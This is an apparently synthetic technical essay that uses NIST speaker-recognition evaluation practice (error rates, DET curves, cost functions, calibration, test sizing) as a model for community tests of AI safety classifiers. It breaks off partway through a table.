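# Designing community tests for AI safeguards on the model of NIST detection evaluations

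## How detectors are scored and what an evaluation campaign is

An evaluation campaign is a recurring test in which many teams run their systems on the same hidden data, under rules that the organizers publish beforehand, and then meet to compare results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, has run several series of these campaigns. One series, which started in 1996, tests programs that recognize a person's voice. Others have covered tasks such as identifying the language someone is speaking or finding keywords in speech.

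Language models have created a need for a newer kind of detector. Many companies that run a chatbot pair it with a classifier, a program that reads each request and each answer and flags the ones that look harmful. It should let through a question about how bleach works but flag a request for a nerve agent recipe, or an answer that supplies one. Such a classifier is called an input-output monitor, and vendors also sell it as a guardrail. Some monitors work in stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that takes little compute and screens all traffic using the internal activations of the company's model Claude, which are the numbers the model computes as it works. The probe sends any suspicious exchange to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation.

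People who rely on a monitor want to know how much harm it misses and how often it raises false alarms. NIST has measured the same two quantities for voice recognition systems, and most of its terms also apply to AI monitors.

### Trials, errors and thresholds

A detection test consists of trials. A trial is one item on which the detector must give a score, so for a monitor it is one request or one exchange. Target trials contain what the detector should find, here harmful content, and non-target trials do not. (In the speaker tests a trial is a pair: recordings of a known person, and a test recording in which that person may or may not be speaking.)

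A higher score means more confidence that the trial is a target. To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every trial that scores above it. The miss rate is the share of target trials that the detector fails to flag. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of non-target trials that it does flag. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends directly on how many targets the organizers put into the test.

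In practice, the scores of targets and non-targets overlap. Gonzalez-Rodriguez explains in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* that a higher threshold then produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and that no threshold eliminates both. Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, called an operating point, so a single detector has many operating points.

### What rare harm does to the alerts

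Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It therefore flags 95 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Someone then has to deal with 10,094 alerts, of which 95, or 0.94%, are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of alerts that are right is

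$$\frac{\pi\,(1-P_{miss})}{\pi\,(1-P_{miss})+(1-\pi)\,P_{fa}}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the false-alarm term dominates the denominator. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of correct alerts only to 0.99%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it, to 1.9%. For half the alerts to be right, the monitor could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits the performance of programs that watch computer systems for break-ins.

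Deployed monitors can have false-alarm rates far below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's staged system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so 0.05% is roughly an upper bound on the false-alarm rate. If the monitor in the example had a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and kept its 95% detection rate, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and 16% of its alerts would be correct.

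Small tests can't establish rates this low. *SITO* (2026) covers six categories of harm in a commercial text-safety service and works out what the service's flags would be worth if 1% of traffic were harmful, a hundred times the share in the example. In the three categories with any false alarm, 18–36% of flags would be correct. In the other three, the service flagged no harmless text at all. But there were only 115 to 118 harmless English cases per category, so the data leave room for a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, at which only one flag in five would be correct. (The harmless texts resembled harmful ones by design, so these figures are pessimistic for ordinary traffic.)

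*The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports 5,899,731 non-target trials and 132,038 target trials in the audio test. Recordings of just 182 people were enough to produce these millions of trials because they could be paired in many combinations. By contrast, each harmless request to a chatbot yields only one trial.

### ROC and DET curves

A detector has many operating points, and a curve through all of them describes it most fully. The older form is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which usually has the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of targets detected on the vertical axis. On linear scales, the curves of good detectors bunch together in the upper left corner and are hard to tell apart. To fix this, Martin, Doddington and colleagues proposed the detection error tradeoff (DET) curve in *The DET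 Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (1997). It plots the miss rate against the false-alarm rate and stretches both axes so that small error rates get more room.

The stretching works by normal deviates. In place of an error rate $p$, the plot shows $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. An error rate of 1% lands at −2.33, 0.1% at −3.09 and 0.01% at −3.72, so each tenfold improvement remains visible. Now suppose that the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean $u_0$, and those of harmful requests a bell curve of the same width with mean $u_1$, and take that width as the unit. For a threshold $c$,

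$$\Phi^{-1}(P_{fa}) = u_0 - c, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(P_{miss}) = c - u_1$$

Adding the two makes the threshold drop out:

$$\Phi^{-1}(P_{miss}) + \Phi^{-1}(P_{fa}) = -(u_1 - u_0) = -d$$

This is a straight line, and a larger separation $d$ moves it toward the lower left, where both errors are small. Real scores only approximate bell curves, but Martin and colleagues typically saw nearly straight lines over a wide part of the range in speaker and language recognition. NIST also marks points on the curve, such as the operating point produced by a team's own decisions and the best one the team could have chosen.

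The monitor in the example has $d = 1.64 + 2.33 = 3.97$. If its scores followed two equal bell curves, moving the threshold would give the following results on the same million requests.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
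| 0.01% | 40% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |

Every row describes the same monitor. An operator who blocks requests automatically might want the last row, while one who just passes alerts to a second check that uses few resources might accept the second row.

### Why single numbers mislead

People often summarize the curve by its equal error rate, the value at which the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the same. In the example it is 2.35%. If every detector's DET curve were a straight line of the same slope, this number would be enough to compare any two detectors, because it would determine $d$. Actual curves differ in slope, bend and cross, and Gonzalez-Rodriguez notes that curves with different shapes can have the same equal error rate. Also, when harm is rare, nobody would run a monitor near this point, because a false-alarm rate of 2.35% means about 23,500 false alarms in the million.

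*The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, reports results for the systems their team from Johns Hopkins University and MIT built for the 2024 speaker evaluation. Two of these had nearly identical equal error rates, 5.26% and 5.29%. On NIST's detection cost function, a sum of the two error rates weighted by the cost of each error and how often it can occur, their best achievable costs were 0.499 and 0.450 (lower is better). In another pair, the system with the better equal error rate (5.33% against 5.81%) had the worse cost (0.500 against 0.483). The cost gap in the second pair is small, and I would not rely much on it alone, but the gap in the first is about 10%.

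The equal error rate can also understate progress from year to year. In *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*, Przybocki, Martin and Le compared the best system of 2005 with the best of 2004. The equal error rate had fallen by about half, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed miss rate of 10% had fallen by a factor of about fifteen. NIST concentrates on operating points like the second, where false alarms are much rarer than misses.

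The area under the ROC curve has a related defect. It averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100% with equal weight, so the region below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the total. A monitor that caught nothing in that region could offset the loss with a slightly higher detection rate at false-alarm rates that no operator would tolerate.

Tests of monitors often use F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which presents a monitor called Iris, reports that Iris and a DeepSeek model nearly tie on F1 for chatbot requests, at 88.8% and 88.5%. But when each threshold is set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model catches 46.6%. This comparison comes from Iris's own paper, so the size of the gap needs outside confirmation. A 5% limit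 is also still loose, as the first row of the table shows.

### One campaign from start to finish

Good measures don't help much if every laboratory applies them to different data. Before 1996, speaker recognition researchers published results from private databases, using different methods and metrics, so nobody could reliably compare their techniques, according to the journal editorial *Two decades into Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. NIST responded with a common test. *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024) reports that the first one involved 10 systems and 4,000 trials, and that about 20 evaluations have followed the same basic idea, with recent ones typically involving hundreds of systems and millions of trials.

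The 2024 evaluation took about six months. NIST (2024) published its plan on June 10, before participants received any data. The plan set out the task, the cost function with its numerical weights, the file formats, the rules and the schedule. NIST revised it four times by early October and kept a dated list of changes, none of which changed the weights. Entry was free, but at least one organization in each team had to have taken part in an earlier evaluation or in an online challenge on telephone speech.

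In July teams could obtain training data and a development set. The development set held recordings of 20 people, mirrored the test conditions and came with the answers. Each team had to enter at least one system built only from a common list of speech data, and could also enter systems built from any other data. This rule helps to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more data, which can be large. The main audio entry from Johns Hopkins and MIT had a cost of 0.574 with the common data and 0.366 with unrestricted data.

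Participants received the test data in September without the answers. They ran their systems on their own computers and returned a score for every trial. Each score was a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is if the trial is a target than if it is not. NIST rejected any submission that left out test segments, so a team could not skip the hard ones.

Participants also agreed to judge each trial independently, using only the recordings that belonged to it. A system that pooled the whole test set could exploit patterns that would be unavailable in use, where a monitor must decide on each request before later ones arrive. The rules also barred anyone from listening to the recordings, watching the videos or transcribing the speech by hand. Both rules depended heavily on trust because participants held the data. Some other NIST campaigns use sequestered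 data, which the evaluator keeps while participants submit their software.

Teams had to submit system descriptions by November 1, a week before the results were due. Each description had to cover the system's components, its training data, its performance on the development set, and the time and memory used per trial. NIST gave a team its results only after confirming that its description met the guidelines. This requirement helps others learn why a system did well, and it prevents a team from getting a score while keeping its method entirely secret.

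A compulsory workshop followed on December 3 and 4 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Teams that sent nobody faced exclusion from future evaluations. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) counts 11 teams from 26 sites. The workshop agenda (NIST, 2024) had nine 20-minute team talks, two one-hour poster sessions and two 90-minute discussions.

NIST's official charts do not name participants. The 2021 report, for instance, identifies teams by codes such as T11 and includes 95% confidence intervals around their costs. Based on those intervals, the best audio system was significantly better than the rest, while the next three did not differ significantly from one another. Under the 2024 rules, a team could publish its own results and identify itself in the charts, but it needed written consent to name other participants or publicly compare itself with them.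 It could not advertise its ranking, even if it came first, or claim that NIST endorsed its product.

Przybocki and colleagues explain that the anonymity is meant to let teams take part, perhaps with high-risk techniques, without fear of public embarrassment. It also means that a company choosing a detector can learn from the charts how good the field is, but not which product to buy.

The work continues after the workshop. In a call for papers for Odyssey 2026, a speaker recognition conference, the organizers acknowledged that usually only preliminary results are ready when the teams meet, and asked for deeper study of the 2024 data. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the audio results, including the effects of language, the amount of speech and the presence of several speakers in one recording. Teams can also rerun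 old systems at this stage. After the 2005 evaluation, a couple of sites ran their old 2004 systems on the new data to check whether the test had simply become easier. It may have become slightly easier, but that explained only a small part of the improvement.

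## Speaker recognition: choosing operating points and error costs

To rank detectors, organizers must decide how many missed targets count as much as one false alarm. NIST's speaker evaluations have always used the same basic formula for this, but NIST has changed the numbers in it several times. The largest change, in 2010, increased the weight of false alarms relative to misses about a hundredfold, and NIST then needed a much larger test to measure them.

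### The cost function and β

The formula gives the average cost of one decision. Let $P$ be the prior, the assumed probability that a trial is a target. A miss costs $C_{miss}$ and can happen only on a target trial. A false alarm costs $C_{FA}$ and can happen only on a non-target trial. The average cost is therefore

$$C_{Det} = C_{miss}\,P\,P_{miss} + C_{FA}\,(1-P)\,P_{fa}$$

This raw value is hard to interpret. Until 2008 NIST used $C_{miss}=10$, $C_{FA}=1$ and $P=0.01$, so a system that rejected every trial had a cost of only 0.1, which looks good and is worthless. Przybocki and colleagues explain the remedy. Someone who never listened to the recordings could reject every trial, at a cost of $C_{miss}P = 0.1$, or accept every trial, at a cost of $C_{FA}(1-P) = 0.99$. NIST divides by the smaller of the two, so a system scores 1.0 if it does no better than the cheaper blind policy. Under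 all the parameters in this section the cheaper policy is to reject everything, and dividing by $C_{miss}P$ leaves

$$C_{Norm} = P_{miss} + \beta\,P_{fa}, \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

(If β were below 1, accepting everything would be cheaper, and the same division would give $P_{fa} + P_{miss}/\beta$.)

β works as an exchange rate: one percentage point of false-alarm rate costs as much as β points of miss rate. Its inverse is also useful. When the false-alarm rate reaches 1/β, false alarms alone bring the cost to 1, and the system is no better than nothing even if it never misses. That limit is 10% for β = 9.9 and 0.1% for β = 999.

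The chatbot monitor from the previous section misses 5% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. With the parameters NIST used until 2008, its cost is 0.05 + 9.9 × 0.01 = 0.149, well below the cost of 1 for having no monitor. With the 2010 parameters, its cost is 0.05 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.04, about ten times that of having no monitor. If the operator raises the threshold until the monitor misses 40% and flags 0.01%, the cost under the 2010 parameters falls to 0.50.

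Real systems sometimes have normalized costs above 1. *Measurement Uncertainties in Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Wu, Martin and colleagues, 2010) lists the costs of twelve systems from the 2008 core test, the only test every team had to take. After normalization, they range from 0.31 to 3.28, and five exceed 1. The teams behind those five had set their own thresholds and would have done better by rejecting every trial.

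The costs and the prior affect the ranking only through β, so a miss cost of 10 with a prior of 1% gives the same ranking as equal costs with a prior of 9.2%. In the chatbot example, 100 requests in a million are harmful, so equal costs would give β = 9,999. An operator who thinks a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm gets β ≈ 100, close to one of the values NIST used in 2024.

### How NIST changed the parameters

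The table shows the parameters and what they would mean for the example monitor if its harmless and harmful scores followed bell curves of equal width with separation $d = 3.97$. The cost is lowest at the threshold where a slight increase would add as much cost from misses as it would remove from false alarms. At that threshold, the density of harmful scores is β times the density of harmless ones. For these bell curves, the threshold is $d/2 + \ln\beta/d$ above the mean of the harmless scores.

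| Evaluation | $C_{miss}$ | $C_{FA}$ | $P$ | β | Best false-alarm rate | Miss rate there | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2008 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.52% | 8% | 0.13 |
| 2010, core test | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 999 | 0.01% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 2016 and 2024, first point | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.08% | 20% | 0.29 |
| 2016 and 2024, second point | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 199 | 0.05% | 26% | 0.35 |

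The monitor is the same in every row, so a cost of 0.50 in 2010 and one of 0.13 in 2008 could describe equally good systems. To allow comparisons across years, NIST (2010) kept the old parameters for most of the optional tests and computed both costs for the core test. (A results page, NIST's *SRE10 Results*, prints the new prior as 0.0001. The plan and the workshop slides both have 0.001.)

According to Gonzalez-Rodriguez, the 2010 change was meant to get systems to set their thresholds well at extremely low false-alarm rates. It seems to have had some effect. *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011) found that many systems had reduced their false-alarm rates, and suggested that the new measure may have helped focus research on a region that matters in many applications. The measure's contribution is uncertain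 because two years of ordinary progress separated the evaluations and much of the data was new. But the 2010 evaluation included telephone conditions almost identical to those of 2008, and NIST encouraged teams to run their unmodified 2008 systems on the new data, so the comparison had some control.

The harsher cost function did not reduce participation. *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) reports a record 58 sites and 113 systems in the core test. It also reports that the lowest cost typically fell at a false-alarm rate between 0.01% and 0.1%, which matches the bell-curve calculation.

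When β is large, a few odd recordings can change how the systems rank. One of the 2010 core conditions, which covered ordinary telephone speech, had 708 target trials and 29,665 non-target trials. Each extra false alarm there added 999/29,665 = 0.034 to the cost, about as much as 24 extra misses. Under the old parameters, it would have added 0.0003.

In 2012 NIST averaged two costs, one with the 2010 parameters and one with a larger prior, so a team could no longer tune its system to a single operating point. NIST's *SRE12 Results* gives two reasons for using the average: it would be more stable, and it would make good calibration important over a wider range of scores.

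The 2012 formula also separated false alarms caused by known impostors from those caused by unknown ones. Participants had received speech from most of the target speakers in advance, and their systems could use information about all of them, so rejecting an impostor who was one of these known speakers was a different problem from rejecting a stranger. NIST weighted the two false-alarm rates by an assumed share of each kind of impostor, so that the mix in the test data did not determine the result.

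NIST (2016) averaged the costs at P = 0.01 and P = 0.005, with equal error costs, and gave no reason for the new priors. A plausible reason is that the task had become harder. The test recordings were phone calls in Tagalog and Cantonese, collected outside North America, while the small labeled development set was in Cebuano and Mandarin. On hard data, a β of 999 pushes every system's cost toward that of rejecting everything. For a detector whose target and non-target scores follow bell curves of equal width, with an equal error rate of 6%, the lowest achievable cost is 0.83 at β = 999 but 0.59 at β = 99. The lower β therefore leaves more room to tell good systems from bad ones.

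The 2024 evaluation used the 2016 values for the cost parameters again. Greenberg and colleagues list updated cost parameters among the 2024 evaluation's new features, so NIST must have used other values at some point in between.

### What the 2024 systems achieved

The 2024 evaluation had tracks for voice, faces in video, and the two together. Villalba and colleagues report a cost of 0.169 for the Johns Hopkins and MIT face system, compared with 0.574 for their main voice entry with the common training data. Combining voice and face lowered the cost to 0.101 with the common speech data and 0.087 with unrestricted data.

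A cost limits both error rates, because neither of its terms can be negative. At a cost of 0.101, the miss rate averages at most 10.1% over the two operating points, and the false-alarm rate at the first point is at most 0.202/99, or about 0.2%. At a cost of 0.574, these limits are 57% and 1.2%. Voice alone was still a weak detector at these operating points, at least on Tunisian recordings with only the common training data.

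Greenberg and colleagues found the same overall pattern, with significant improvements from adding video to audio and from unrestricted training data. Some other results were less expected. Certain systems did better when they learned a voice from three 10-second recordings than from three 60-second ones, and single-model systems were competitive with those that fused several models.

### The prior describes a use, not the test set

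The prior P = 0.001 describes a possible application in which one trial in a thousand is a target. Przybocki and colleagues write that the value "need not, and does not" match the share of targets in the data, and a footnote in the 2010 plan makes the same point.

The 2008 core test had about 20,000 target scores and 80,000 non-target scores, so 20% of its trials were targets, far above the declared prior of 1%. If NIST had plugged the 20% into the formula with its usual error costs, β would have been 0.4 instead of 9.9. Accepting everyone without using the speech would then have scored better than rejecting everyone, and the scoring would have favored systems that accepted speakers readily.

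Organizers need extra targets to measure miss rates reliably. At the declared prior of 0.001, the 2010 telephone condition would have had about 30 targets alongside its 29,665 non-targets. A system with a 10% miss rate would have missed only three targets, too few for a reliable estimate. NIST used 708 targets instead. The extra targets do not distort the detection cost, because the miss rate is calculated over targets alone and the false-alarm rate over non-targets alone, and the prior is applied afterward to weight the two rates.

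### The rule of 30 and the growth of the tests

Speaker recognition researchers decide how many trials a test needs using a rule of thumb from George Doddington, who worked on the NIST evaluations for many years. The rule is to collect enough trials to observe at least 30 errors of each kind. The number comes from counting statistics. If errors are rare and independent, a count of $k$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}$, so its relative uncertainty is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. For 30 errors this is 18%. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a 90% interval, so one can be about 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one.

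Getting 30 false alarms takes 30,000 non-target trials at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 300,000 at 0.01%. Martin and Greenberg give 30,000 as the number needed for each condition. Five of the nine conditions in the 2010 core test had between 27,000 and 30,000 non-target trials, so they roughly met that requirement. But the false-alarm rate at the best operating point could be as low as 0.01%, and at that rate such a condition would yield about three false alarms.

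Teams asked for more trials, and NIST added an optional extended test, planned to have about 300,000 non-target trials per condition. Seven conditions exceeded that number. The other two had 82,551 and 70,500 because there were not enough recordings.

The core test also grew, from about 54,000 trials in 2006 to almost 100,000 in 2008 and 570,176 in 2010. The literature often gives 750,000 for 2010, but that was the ceiling in the plan. The extended test had 6,451,524 trials in 2010. In 2012 the core test reached 1,381,603 trials and the extended test 67 million.

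The effect on precision follows from the formula for the cost. If trials are independent and the threshold is fixed, the variance of the normalized cost is

$$\frac{P_{miss}(1-P_{miss})}{N_{target}} + \beta^2\,\frac{P_{fa}(1-P_{fa})}{N_{non}}$$

The second term dominates when β is large because β is squared. On the 2010 telephone condition, the example monitor would have a cost of 0.13 ± 0.02 at β = 9.9 and 0.50 ± 0.12 at β = 999 (95% intervals). On the extended version of that condition, which had 7,169 targets and 408,950 non-targets, the interval at β = 999 would shrink to ±0.03.

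The *ABC* team, which included Brno University of Technology, ran into the same limit while preparing, when it tried to make its own trial lists long enough to produce 30 false alarms at the lowest-cost point. *ABC system description for NIST SRE 2010* reports that calibration generally broke down with fewer than 30. For a chatbot monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the rule requires 60,000 harmless requests.

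### Trials that depend on each other

The rule of 30 assumes that errors are independent. Speaker trials violate this assumption because NIST makes many of them by reusing the same recordings in different pairs. If one person's voice confuses a system, it can cause false alarms in dozens of trials.

Wu and colleagues used a bootstrap to put error bars on the 2008 costs. They randomly resampled the target scores and the non-target scores separately, with replacement, recomputed the cost, and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty. The best system had a normalized cost of 0.308, with a 95% interval from 0.300 to 0.317. The next best had a cost of 0.337, with an interval from 0.325 to 0.349.

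This procedure treats every score as independent. Wu and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that, for the area under the ROC curve, the bootstrap agrees closely with an analytical formula. But the formula also assumes independent scores, so this agreement cannot show that the scores are independent. They also suggest that the large number of scores may have weakened the effect of the dependence, which is possible, but they don't test it there. Where dependence matters, they recommend resampling whole groups of related scores.

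The difference can be large. In the standard formula for grouped data, groups of $m$ trials whose errors have correlation $\rho$ multiply the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 30,000 trials in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The test is then only as precise as one with about 5,000 independent trials, and its error bars should be 2.4 times as wide. These numbers are illustrative, but if the 2008 intervals were widened that much, those of the two best systems would overlap.

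### A few speakers cause many of the errors

Some people are much harder for a system than others. Gonzalez-Rodriguez describes an analysis of the 1998 evaluation in which Doddington and colleagues sorted speakers into types named after animals. Most speakers are sheep, on whom systems perform normally. Goats are hard to recognize, so they cause misses. Lambs are easy to impersonate and wolves are good at passing for other people, so both cause false alarms.

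The problem arises partly because a single threshold applies to every speaker. A system may separate each speaker from impostors well, yet give one speaker's impostors higher scores than another speaker's genuine recordings. Many teams therefore normalized their scores. They compared each speaker's model with recordings of other people, then subtracted the mean of those scores from each test score and divided the result by their standard deviation. This puts speakers' scores on roughly the same scale, but it works less well when the test recordings differ from those used for normalization.

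An overall miss rate does not show this unevenness. A rate of 10% could mean that the system misses everyone one time in ten, or that it misses a tenth of the people every time. In the second case, only testing more people would make the estimate more precise. The 2021 audio test used 182 people. If the system missed a tenth of them every time, the 95% interval on the miss rate would be about ±4.4 percentage points, however many trials NIST made from their recordings. A test of monitors that used thousands of rewordings of a few dozen attacks would have the same weakness.

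The choice of impostors also affects the false-alarm rate. In *The Effect of Target/Non-Target Age Difference on Speaker Recognition Performance*, Doddington used the extended 2010 trials to compare pairs of people of different ages. An age gap of five years reduced the false-alarm rate significantly, and a gap of forty years or more could reduce it by up to a factor of ten, depending on the system and the condition. If an organizer replaced half of a set of same-age impostors with impostors at least forty years older or younger than the target, the false-alarm rate could fall by 45% with no improvement in the system. NIST avoids the most obvious form of this problem by never pairing a man with a woman, since those trials would be too easy.

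### Averaging over partitions

Because difficulty varies so much, a pooled score depends on how many trials of each kind the test contains. In 2010 NIST considered it inappropriate to pool the core test and reported nine conditions separately, which avoided the problem but gave no single ranking.

Since at least 2016, NIST has divided the trials into partitions, computed the cost within each, and averaged the results. The 2024 plan divided the audio trials into eight partitions by the speaker's sex, whether the two recordings came from the same kind of source (telephone or video), and whether they were in the same language. Each partition counts for one eighth of the average, whatever its size.

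Villalba and colleagues break down the cost of a voice system that they recalibrated after the evaluation:

| Trials | Common training data | Unrestricted data |
|---|---|---|
| All, averaged over partitions | 0.541 | 0.331 |
| Same source | 0.439 | 0.269 |
| Different source | 0.644 | 0.393 |
| Same language | 0.527 | 0.311 |
| Different language | 0.556 | 0.350 |
| Men | 0.588 | 0.341 |
| Women | 0.495 | 0.320 |

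Changing the source hurt performance much more than changing the language did. If nine tenths of the trials had used matching sources and NIST had pooled all the trials, the first system's cost would have been about 0.46 instead of 0.54. Averaging across conditions prevents an organizer from changing the result through the mix of trials, even by accident.

An average still lets a strong partition offset a weak one, so a reader given only the 0.541 would not see the 0.644. Small partitions also add disproportionate noise. In the smallest 2010 condition, with 290 targets, a miss rate of 20% would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points even if the trials were independent, compared with 0.5 points for 7,169 targets. An organizer who adds partitions must therefore add trials to each of them.

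### Whose costs are these?

One objection is that no actual user has NIST's β. Przybocki and colleagues concede that the parameters are "inherently application specific", and Gonzalez-Rodriguez gives examples with very different values. A low-stakes telephone service does not want to annoy its genuine customers, who make most of the calls. If they make 95% of the calls and the two errors have equal costs, β is about 0.05. Someone searching a huge archive for one voice might expect one match in 100,000 recordings, which gives β = 99,999, again with equal costs.

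The choice of β can reverse a ranking. Suppose one product with a fixed threshold misses 10% of targets and flags 0.5% of non-targets, while another misses 30% and flags 0.05%. The first has the lower cost when β is below about 44, and the second when β is above that. The first product would therefore rank higher under NIST's pre-2010 parameters, and the second under its 2024 parameters.

Choosing a metric without stated error costs still implies a choice of costs. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026), the rules of a recent speaker verification challenge outside NIST, makes the equal error rate its primary metric and uses NIST's formula with β = 99 only as a secondary one. If the two score distributions are bell curves of equal width, the point where the error rates are equal is the best operating point when β = 1. With the challenge's prior of 1%, β = 1 implies that a miss costs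 99 times as much as a false alarm, while β = 99 implies equal costs.

NIST (2008) stated in a disclaimer to its results that it had chosen the data, protocols and metrics to support research, and that these do not indicate how well systems would work in applications. The results "should not be interpreted as a product testing exercise". NIST repeated the disclaimer in 2010 and 2012. Most of the commercial developers had entered research systems rather than products on sale.

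This is a reasonable defense of the campaigns. A shared target can direct research even if it matches nobody's needs exactly, and the 2010 results are some evidence that it did. For a buyer, a system's miss and false-alarm rates at a given threshold are more useful than its rank, because the buyer can use them to calculate the cost for any β. A buyer can't do this with only a published average of two costs over eight partitions.

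## Speaker recognition: requiring calibrated scores

The costs in the previous section depend on the threshold each system uses. An evaluator who has the answers can find the best threshold afterward, but an operator must choose one without knowing which trials are targets. NIST therefore bases its main ranking on thresholds that it or the teams fix in advance. Since 2012 it has also required scores from which anyone can work out the right threshold.

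### Actual and minimum cost

Through 2010, teams had to submit a score and a yes-or-no decision for every trial. In its 2010 plan, NIST explained that choosing thresholds is a necessary part of any speaker detection system and "a challenging research problem in and of itself".

NIST computes two costs for each submission. The actual cost uses the threshold fixed in advance, while the minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost, which NIST finds using the labels. The difference between them is the calibration loss, which comes from a badly placed threshold. The remaining cost comes from the overlap between target and non-target scores, which no threshold can remove.

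Calibration loss can change the distance between teams. With unrestricted training data, the main voice entry from Johns Hopkins and MIT in 2024 had a minimum cost of 0.318 and an actual cost of 0.366. *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.380 and 0.387 for the ABC team, which again included Brno University of Technology. The Johns Hopkins and MIT entry led by 0.062 on minimum cost but by only 0.021 on actual cost, because its calibration loss was about seven times as large.

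This can penalize a good detector for a mistake that a single number would fix, but finding that number takes labeled data from the place where the detector will run, which an operator may not have. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) points out that minimum cost is useful in early research, when people mostly want to know what a method could achieve. Like minimum cost, a DET curve is optimistic, because it shows which operating points exist but not how to reach one.

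### Why the right threshold is log β

A log-likelihood ratio makes the threshold a matter of arithmetic. If $s$ is the evidence in a trial, it is

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p(s\mid \text{target})}{p(s\mid \text{non-target})}$$

A value of $\ell = 0$ means the evidence favors neither side, and 4.6 means the evidence is about 99 times as probable if the trial is a target as if it is not. The odds that the trial is a target are $e^{\ell}$ times the prior odds $P/(1-P)$.

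The operator should flag the trial if letting it pass has the higher expected cost:

$$C_{miss}\,P(\text{target}\mid s) \;\ge\; C_{FA}\,P(\text{non-target}\mid s)$$

Dividing both sides by $C_{miss}\,P(\text{non-target}\mid s)$ leaves the odds on the left. Moving the prior odds to the right then gives

$$e^{\ell} \;\ge\; \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P} = \beta$$

So the threshold is $\ln\beta$ for any costs and prior, and finding it doesn't require the test labels. It was 2.29 for the parameters NIST used until 2008 and 6.91 for those used in 2010. The two operating points used in 2024 have thresholds of 4.60 and 5.29.

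Log-likelihood ratios are also easy to combine, because those from independent pieces of evidence can be added. Villalba and colleagues merged their voice and face systems in 2024 by summing the two scores for each trial.

### From yes or no to compulsory ratios

For years, teams could submit the score for each decision on any scale, because only the order of the scores affected the DET curve and the minimum cost. NIST (2006) suggested that teams submit likelihood ratios because such scores "can be used to serve any application". Teams that declared their scores to be likelihood ratios also got a measure of how good those ratios were. The 2010 plan kept likelihood ratios optional and asked for their logarithms.

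NIST (2012) required scores to be log-likelihood ratios, citing general acceptance among participants, and stopped collecting decisions. NIST now applies the threshold $\ln\beta$ to the scores, and the resulting cost is the actual cost. A team that submits scores on another scale therefore gets a higher actual cost.

This change would have achieved little if NIST had scored only one operating point. Brümmer and de Villiers show that a team could get around it by taking any raw score, subtracting its preferred threshold, and adding $\ln\beta$. The resulting scores have exactly the same actual cost as the team's old decisions, but they need not be calibrated at other thresholds. In 2012 NIST made this harder by averaging the costs at two thresholds, 4.60 and 6.91, but the two thresholds in 2024 are only 0.70 apart. So although the 2024 plan describes the series as measuring "system-calibrated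 performance", its main metric tests calibration only in a fairly narrow band.

### What a constant error in the scores does

Suppose a detector outputs true log-likelihood ratios, and these follow a bell curve with mean 8 for targets and −8 for non-targets, both with standard deviation 4. (These numbers satisfy the definition of a log-likelihood ratio, because at any score $x$ the target curve is $e^{x}$ times as high as the non-target curve.) The means are four standard deviations apart, so this detector is about as good as the chatbot monitor in the earlier examples.

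At β = 99 the threshold is 4.60. The miss rate is the share of the target curve below the threshold, $\Phi((4.60-8)/4) = 19.7\%$, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the non-target curve above it, $\Phi(-(4.60+8)/4) = 0.082\%$. The normalized cost is 0.197 + 99 × 0.00082 = 0.28.

Now add the same constant to every score and leave the threshold alone.

| Scores | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Actual cost | Minimum cost |
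|---|---|---|---|---|
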